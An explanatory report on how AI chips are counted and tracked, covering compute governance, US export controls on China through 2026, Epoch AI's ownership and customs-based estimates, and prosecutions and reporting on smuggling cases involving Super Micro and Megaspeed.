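# Tracking where AI chips go, legally and illegally, to judge misuse risk and allocate computing power

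## What is being tracked, and why chips can be tracked at all

AI chip tracking means trying to find out where the processors that train and run artificial intelligence are, who owns them and who uses them. Governments do it to enforce trade rules and to decide who should get scarce chips. Researchers and journalists do it to work out how much AI a country or company could build, and what someone could do with chips diverted from their intended users. Most of the work so far, and therefore most of the evidence, concerns the United States' effort since October 2022 to keep its best chips out of China.

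An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The best known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which evolved from chips for video games, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI chips are expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation outside China for about $100 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of chip sales, calculates that this is $25,000 per chip.

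Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a bare count misleads. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any set of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers (a compact format now common in AI work), divide by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

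H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The speeds come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. Two chips Nvidia designed for China show why. For the H800, Nvidia slowed the links between chips, which H100e doesn't measure but which matter when thousands of chips work on one job. For the H20, it greatly reduced arithmetic speed but kept fast memory, so the chip counts for little in H100e but is still good at running trained models.

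### From factory to cloud customer

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. TSMC then packages each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI lists among the three main components of an accelerator. Very few firms can do any of this work. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix supply the key parts, and packaging alone held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. Manufacturers therefore know exactly which chips they have made, but the public doesn't, because most designers never publish exact sales.

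The chip next goes into a server, typically with seven others, or into a rack of 72. Nvidia assembles only some of these itself. One 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put Nvidia's own H100 servers at a fifth of its data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest. This is the first stage at which the chip becomes harder to track. Nvidia's annual report distinguishes direct customers, including distributors, server makers and cloud companies, from the indirect customers who buy from them. Nvidia invoices the direct customers and estimates where the chips end up. In fiscal 2026 it attributed 76% of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe.

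Resellers make chips even harder to track. They commonly hold far more stock than they are selling, to guard against shortages and price rises, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). Nvidia may therefore have recorded the sale of a chip that is sitting in a warehouse and has no user yet. The report suggests that these stocks may have supplied Chinese firms hoarding chips before new controls took effect.

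Chips become conspicuous again once they reach a data centre, because the building needs land, permits, cooling and a lot of electricity. The last link, from the chips to their users, is the hardest to see. Many users never own a chip but rent time on one over a network, perhaps from another continent, and only the cloud company has their account and billing records. This is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the computing power that AI developers use separately from what they own.

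Google's TPUs pass through fewer hands. Google sets the high-level design, the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, and most of the chips go into Google's own data centres. This leaves fewer chances for chips to be diverted, but also fewer sales to count, so Epoch AI has to infer the volumes from Broadcom's remarks about its revenue.

### The case for governing AI through its chips

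The idea that hardware is the part of AI a government can get hold of predates the current controls. Researchers at OpenAI wrote in 2020 that chips are made of materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the argument in full. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, and is the source of most of the vocabulary in this field.

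They start from the inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute, plus the people who put these together. Compute matters a great deal at the leading edge. The amount used in notable systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years. They argue that compute has four properties that make it governable.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and facilities of that kind are hard to hide. Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. This isn't true of algorithms. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is *quantifiable*, since one can count chips and look up their speed and memory,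 whereas nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory employs. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. ASML was the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC made the large majority of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four criteria. No other input rates nearly as high. A trained model, which is a file, rates low on detectability and quantifiability.

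Three of the properties are more or less physical facts, but concentration describes an industry and can change. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, with Google second. (That share is of all AI chips, so it does not show a fall from the 90% figure, which is for GPUs.) Both companies depend on TSMC. Huawei no longer does, because it developed a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips after export controls cut it off. Those chips made up about 6% of the units sold in 2025, and they can't be tracked through TSMC's or Nvidia's records.

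What would a government do with chips it could track? The paper describes three capacities.

- *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. The means include estimates from public information, compulsory reports of large training runs, and an international register of chips.
- *Allocation* means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidising beneficial research or by withholding chips from a rival.
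- *Enforcement* means making rules stick. Here the ideas become more exotic: chips that refuse to link up into large clusters, chips that stop working without a renewed digital licence, training runs that need several parties' consent.

Not every author favoured these measures, and the paper calls technical enforcement "highly speculative". *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, Flaherty's trade-press account, reports the paper's warning that a register could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

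Tracking compute has limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Someone might split a training run across many small sites, if the methods for that improve. Denying people chips also gives them reasons to smuggle chips, rent them abroad and eventually build their own supply chain.

The most serious limit of chip tracking for judging misuse risk is that some dangerous things can be done with very little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), with $200 and a single GPU. Better algorithms also lower the compute needed for any given ability every year, even as the best models need more. Chip tracking is therefore a decent guide to who could be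 at the frontier, but it gets steadily worse at showing who could do a particular harmful thing that was hard two years ago.

By the paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a government could watch them closely and leave practically all other computing alone.

### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

The largest use of this leverage is the American control of chip exports to China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers. The rules have changed often, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser. Except where it names another source, the outline below follows a Congressional Research Service report that covers events up to the start of December 2026.

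- **October 2022.** BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800, which fall just below the limits.
- **October 2023.** BIS closes that gap by looking at a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. It also extends the licence requirement to firms with headquarters in China wherever they operate. Nvidia designs the H20.
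- **December 2024.** New controls cover high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into three tiers and caps the computing power most of them can import.
- **April to August 2025.** The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, announces in May that it will not apply the Diffusion Rule, and then approves H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
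- **January 2026.** BIS moves from presuming denial to case-by-case review for the H200, a stronger chip, on conditions that include a cap on Chinese shipments at half the volume going to US users, as the Federal Register (2026) sets out.
- **November 2026.** BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. It adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies, and for data centres that give Chinese firms significant remote access to chips. "Significant" means more than 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s.

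Congress has considered going further with bills such as the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms on the chips.

A licence requirement blocks some sales and produces a record of the others, showing who applied, for how many chips and for what purpose. Between May 2025 and November 2026, an ordinary Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy advanced chips without a licence. The Congressional Research Service argues that BIS therefore could not see sales that licensing would have revealed, and had to react to press reports instead.

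### Lawful, unlawful and contested distribution

Most AI chips move lawfully under these rules, for example when a US cloud company installs them in an Ohio data centre or an approved Chinese firm receives licensed H200s.

Some chips are moved illegally, either through diversion, where a buyer entitled to the chips passes them to someone who isn't, or through smuggling, where someone carries them into a forbidden country. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors have accused several Supermicro employees of routing $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary that sent the servers containing them on to China.

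A large area lies between these, where people disagree about what the law was. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies are one example. After BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether such a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia still needed a licence to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (Quartz, 2026). The licence requirement dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations, so dropping the rule seemed to drop the requirement too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the requirement had applied all along. It also stated that bona fide data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already had.

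Companies can also use chips remotely. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly supplied $7.5 billion worth of Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. The export rules covered shipping chips but did not clearly cover renting them out. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop firms circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements of this sort "contestable".

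Location is therefore a poor guide to legality. If a Malaysian firm owns a rack of Blackwell chips in Malaysia in early 2026 and rents it to a European bank, the arrangement is legal. If the firm rents it to a Chinese AI company instead, the legality is disputed. If that company's local subsidiary owns the rack without a licence, BIS says there is a violation, and if the rack is awaiting shipment to Shenzhen, nobody doubts there is one. Satellite images would show the same building in all four cases. Any count of "China's chips" therefore depends on which of these cases it includes.

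## Company accounts and trade records: who lawfully owns the chips

No public list shows who owns the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate ownership from financial information. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, its largest customers report what they spend on equipment, and analysts and journalists supply prices and orders. Epoch AI has made the most detailed public attempt to combine these sources. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then divides them among owners. Epoch AI relies heavily on findings that research firms publish for free, and warns that its figures are no substitute for those firms' paid research.

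### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with "compute" revenue, which excludes most of the cables and switches that connect chips. This revenue was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024. Epoch AI subtracts between 1% and 5% for software and rented computing, then divides each quarter's remainder among chip models. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish that split, but its executives often give clues when they talk to investors. They put Blackwell sales at $11 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025 and at nearly 70% of compute revenue the quarter after.

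Dividing by price then gives the number of chips:

chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price of the model

Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of the H20, its slowed-down chip for China, in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI puts the price that year at $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, which implies sales of between 354,000 and 460,000 chips. The revenue figure comes from Nvidia itself, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the price.

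Chip prices are uncertain because Nvidia seems to have stopped publishing list prices for its flagship AI products after 2020, large buyers get discounts, and press figures may refer to either a bare chip or its share of a whole server's price. By one breakdown, a server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Epoch AI therefore uses a price range for each model and year. For an H100 or the later H200, the range is $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, falling to $22,000 to $30,000 by 2025.

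Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive provide one good check on these estimates. He reported that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is close (6.84 million against 7 million), but its Blackwell count is about 15% too low. This matters because a Blackwell chip is a good deal faster than a Hopper and counts for more in H100e. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hoppers or assumed too high a price for Blackwells. It considered the match close enough and didn't try to resolve the difference.

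Epoch AI uses different methods for other designers. Google's TPUs had no market price while Google was the only buyer, so Epoch AI estimates what the parts cost and adds Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it uses one volume figure that Amazon disclosed and a minimum based on the large data centres known to be full of them. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, it can use the number of units made and sold from the company's annual report.

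Epoch AI says the 90% confidence intervals on these figures typically span a factor of two. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. Its totals include broken and retired chips, but this probably makes little difference because sales have grown so fast.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes that this share includes chips those customers buy through server makers, because so much of Nvidia's hardware is sold through intermediaries that direct purchases alone would be unlikely to reach half.

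Nvidia's figures for the big companies' share are hard to compare across quarters because they don't always cover the same companies. In some quarters Nvidia gives a share for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In others it gives one for "hyperscalers", which also includes Meta. Cloud providers made up about 50% for much of 2025, and hyperscalers "slightly over 50%" in the quarter ending in January 2026. Since only the later figure includes Meta, the big companies' share had fallen, even though the two numbers are nearly the same.

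Epoch AI divides the half among companies using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg estimates each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips that cloud companies don't buy, so Epoch AI converts these shares by assuming that data centres bring in 88% of the total. It then adjusts the results to fit Nvidia's statements.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg, January 2025) | Hopper chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
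|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | about 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | 7–8% |

Buyers' accounts provide another check. Companies report their capital expenditure, though not how much of it goes on chips. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at the 11% that analysts gave for 2024, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to 13%. This check works badly for Amazon, whose capital spending also covers warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on data centres for its own TPUs.

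Epoch AI uses different methods for some owners. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it uses the capacity of the company's data centres, which it measures partly from satellite images. For China, it counts the revenue from chips Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits, since nearly all of them went there, and adds the A100s Nvidia sold before the controls began. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad.

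The final step is a simulation that repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value from the range for each input. Epoch AI reports the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the interval. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because both intervals are wide partly due to uncertainty about the total number of Nvidia chips, and a higher total would raise both estimates together.

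### How many chips, and whose

Google owned around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's computing power from AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world total was therefore about 20 million. TPUs made up almost 4 million of Google's total (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four hyperscalers relied mostly on Nvidia chips.

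Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The five companies in the table held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's calculations from the same data. Much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, the largest of which is CoreWeave. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for what it calls "sovereign AI", projects supported by governments outside the US. Companies seem to own most of these projects, so the category overlaps with the others.

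Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers. Their stock grew almost fivefold in two years, from 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in chipbriefing's chip industry newsletter, *Weekly*. The newspaper relied on Epoch AI among other sources, so this is not independent confirmation. China's share of the world's stock shrank over the same period. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of China's computing power, at least by the chips' stated specifications, because Nvidia's official sales there had stopped.

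These Chinese figures leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The smuggled chips are a sizable omission, since Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e.

Some sold chips may also not be running yet, because servers take time to reach a data centre and go into operation. Epoch AI puts sales up to the third quarter of 2025 at about 16 million H100e. If installation takes one quarter, all of those were running at the end of the year. If it takes two, only about 12 million were. So between a fifth and two fifths of the 20 million may not have been running by then.

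The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and the stock of chips has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, with computing power of 2 million H100e. That is half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025, and more than all the computing power Chinese companies lawfully owned then. Some of these chips may not belong to Google, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic during 2026. Across all designers, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

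Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

### When the invoice has the wrong country or the wrong name

So far the method uses company accounts to find out how much was sold and, roughly, who bought it. The accounts are a poor guide to where the chips went, because the table of revenue by country in Nvidia's annual report records where Nvidia sent the bill. In fiscal 2025 that table put 18% of revenue, nearly $24 billion, in Singapore, which ranked second by this measure, ahead of China. According to the same report, customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue.

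The 16-point gap shows only that at least $20 billion of goods went somewhere other than the billing address. It is not evidence for or against smuggling, because a multinational with its purchasing office in Singapore and its data centre in Texas produces the same gap as a reseller that buys in Singapore and ships to Shenzhen.

Nvidia has since changed the table, and for fiscal 2026 it groups revenue by where the customer has its headquarters. This fixes the Singapore figure but moves the problem to Taiwan, where the big server makers are based, so Nvidia has to estimate who the end customers there are. If a Taiwanese firm builds servers for a Singaporean cloud company whose users are in China, Nvidia's revenue from the chips counts as Taiwanese.

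Invoices can also name someone other than the real buyer. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of US rules. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) in a Huawei Ascend 910B. The die matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and Huawei had all of them. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for about a million 910Cs, before losses in packaging.

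In TSMC's accounts, these looked like ordinary sales to an ordinary customer, and only a physical teardown revealed the problem. The case also complicates the idea that China's stock of Huawei chips is home-made. Epoch AI's total counts an Ascend chip with one of these dies as a Huawei chip, which is correct about the owner, but a factory in Taiwan made the silicon.

### What customs records add

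American officials have increasingly asked about shipments instead. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the US wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there. He said American officials were worried that servers might "suddenly move to another ship".

When goods lawfully cross a border, a customs entry records their category, value, and exporting and importing countries. Governments publish national totals from these entries, and in some countries researchers can also get the individual entries, which name the exporter and the importer. These records are well suited to tracking AI chips because Taiwan is where companies package nearly all of the advanced ones, so most of the world's supply has to leave Taiwan.

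In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates based on customs records, plus domestic production in countries that make their own chips. It estimated that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share was 78% for the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China's share was higher by number of chips, at 18%, because Chinese buyers depend more on slower models.

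These shares are based on where chips are, not who owns them. The 72% covers chips in the United States, while the 71% in the ownership figures covers chips that five American companies own anywhere in the world. Chips in a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia therefore count towards the 71% but not the 72%. China's 10% is about twice its share by ownership. Part of the gap may come from the different periods the figures cover, and part from restricted servers that Chinese customs recorded on arrival although nobody had a licence to send them.

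The main weakness of customs data is that its categories are too broad. Nvidia classifies accelerators and graphics cards under code 8473.30, which covers computer parts in general. Complete systems also share codes with much simpler machines, and Tom's Hardware points out that the codes alone can't distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. Analysts have to infer what was shipped from its value, route and timing. For example, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose sharply after US restrictions on China. The shipments looked like AI hardware, but analysts couldn't confirm this from the code.

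Trade records also miss chips built into other products. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) tried to reconcile US trade figures for chips of every kind. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes roughly 10%, yet it reports importing only $40 billion worth, or 3% of world imports. Production and reported imports together therefore account for only half of what the country uses. Most of the missing chips presumably arrive inside phones, cars and servers, and customs officers record the product rather than the chips inside it. Any estimate for AI chips therefore has to track servers and computer parts as well as chips.

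Unlike company accounts, customs data lets researchers compare two governments' independent records of the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares these records for servers and finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling because a smuggler has reason to misdeclare the goods or their destination when exporting them, while the Chinese importer, who breaks no Chinese law, has much less. But the gap doesn't prove smuggling, since trade statistics often disagree for other reasons. Importing countries tend to record where goods were made and exporting countries where they are going, so a server that travels through a third country can appear in only one country's records of the trade.

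National totals don't include company names, so identifying the firms involved requires examining individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade records with company registers and Chinese government documents. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip H100 server. C4ADS also found in the Chinese documents that universities and research institutes had obtained 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked credentials.

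These amounts are tiny compared with a $3.2 billion gap. C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, and says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. The method would miss chips that a smuggler declared as "computer parts". It is best for finding leads, such as named companies and repeated routes, that an investigator can follow up.

### From owners to machines and users

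Another approach is to list the machines themselves. In 2025 researchers compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, press articles and other public sources. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%. Unlike a revenue model, such a list ties a quantity of chips to a particular site and operator. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, and coverage was uneven because some companies and sectors publicise their machines while others don't. The researchers thought the split between countries was still broadly representative. Because most of the capacity is missing, however, a few large unannounced sites could shift the split by several percentage points, and operators with a reason to hide are the least likely to be listed.

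Epoch AI's ownership data covers most of the world's stock of AI chips but doesn't show which country they are in. Their location can't be inferred from the owner's nationality, because American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad. The data also counts rented computing power under the cloud company that provides it, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned very few chips at the end of 2025, barely appear in it.

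How the owners use their chips is even harder to determine. Google's 5 million H100e serve its own AI laboratory, its search and advertising systems, and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI can't say which of these three uses takes the most capacity at Google or the other hyperscalers, even though these are listed companies that publish quarterly accounts.

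## Prosecutions and investigative reporting: what known smuggling cases reveal

Trade statistics can suggest that servers went missing between Malaysia and China, but identifying the people who moved them requires messages, invoices or the servers themselves. Prosecutors and journalists have obtained these in a growing number of cases, which provide the most detailed evidence available of how restricted chips reach China. Much of this evidence is still allegation. An indictment contains what prosecutors think they can prove, and a grand jury approves it after hearing only their side. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it establishes the guilt of only the person who entered it.

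### Super Micro

In the largest prosecution, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert to China about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who had been general manager of its Taiwanese arm; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the government.

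Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers as if for its own use and passed them on to buyers in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that names a Bangkok firm, OBON, as the recipient. Grunewald points out that servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing the orders with the country's data-centre capacity would therefore have given reason to question them.

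In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers on site, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real machines had already left for China. Even if all 2,107 had been real, at around $300,000 each they would have accounted for only about a quarter of the $2.5 billion. The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Prosecutors say they have a recording of Sun and others disguising equipment just before the visit, and that Sun then answered the inspectors' questions under a false identity. If these allegations are true, counting servers on a date the buyer knows in advance provides only weak evidence that the chips are there.

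On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one and added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental company, and customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the department also alleges one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. According to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026), the indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially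 linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

Much of the new material comes from text messages. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and of agency reports. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and told him in a text that Megaspeed was the real buyer. They also accuse Liaw of pressing worried compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report. On this account, Super Micro's staff spotted a bad customer, but Liaw, one of the company's founders, bypassed its controls.

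Sun is the only defendant whose guilt has been established so far. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang and Shao are fugitives, and Shao is probably in China, so a jury may never hear the case against either of them.

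The link to Megaspeed is the newest and least tested part of the case. The indictment alleges that Megaspeed helps divert Nvidia technology while posing as an ordinary cloud business, but Megaspeed is not a defendant and says its business is lawful. Sun entered his plea two months before this indictment became public. His plea does not by itself prove anything about Megaspeed, though his testimony could.

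The first charges came about two and a half years after the alleged scheme began. In December 2026 the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the investigation had lasted "over a year".

### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Officials had been suspicious of Megaspeed since at least 2024, when the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible diversion by the company. Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and it quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. The public learned of it mainly through a New York Times investigation in October 2025. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees.

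Bloomberg then tried to count the chips using customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. The data showed that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Thairath Online reports. More than half were Blackwells. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and, according to Grunewald, found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000.

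A gap of that size would matter, because Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US began allowing those sales. It's not entirely clear what the gap consists of. In Grunewald's account, Nvidia looked for chips and couldn't find them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, also drawing on Bloomberg, instead describes an error in a sales figure: Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and the count was 50,000 too low, so Nvidia may not have known about some of its partners' sales. Neither account shows that any chip reached China.

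Nvidia's replies have changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it gave no number. Later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one". But Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia would not discuss this with Bloomberg. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In November 2026 it announced its own audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

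Recent imports could innocently explain part of the gap. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, the last month of the count, and these may well have still been in a warehouse at the time of the audit. If none had reached a data centre by then, they would account for about a third of the gap.

The same shipment also seems to conflict with Nvidia's statement that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. That permission doesn't obviously cover $787 million of new chips, although server makers may have delivered stock they already held.

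Nvidia has also given several accounts of why it cut Megaspeed off. Jensen Huang told senators that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where the company seemed reluctant to let Nvidia see "some of the boxes". In about August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity about Alice Huang, the executive who had led Megaspeed (she is not related to Jensen Huang). US investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, the month before the ban, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). In November 2025, five months after the ban supposedly began, Nvidia said it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Some of these statements may be compatible, but together they make Nvidia's assurances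 poor evidence of where the chips are.

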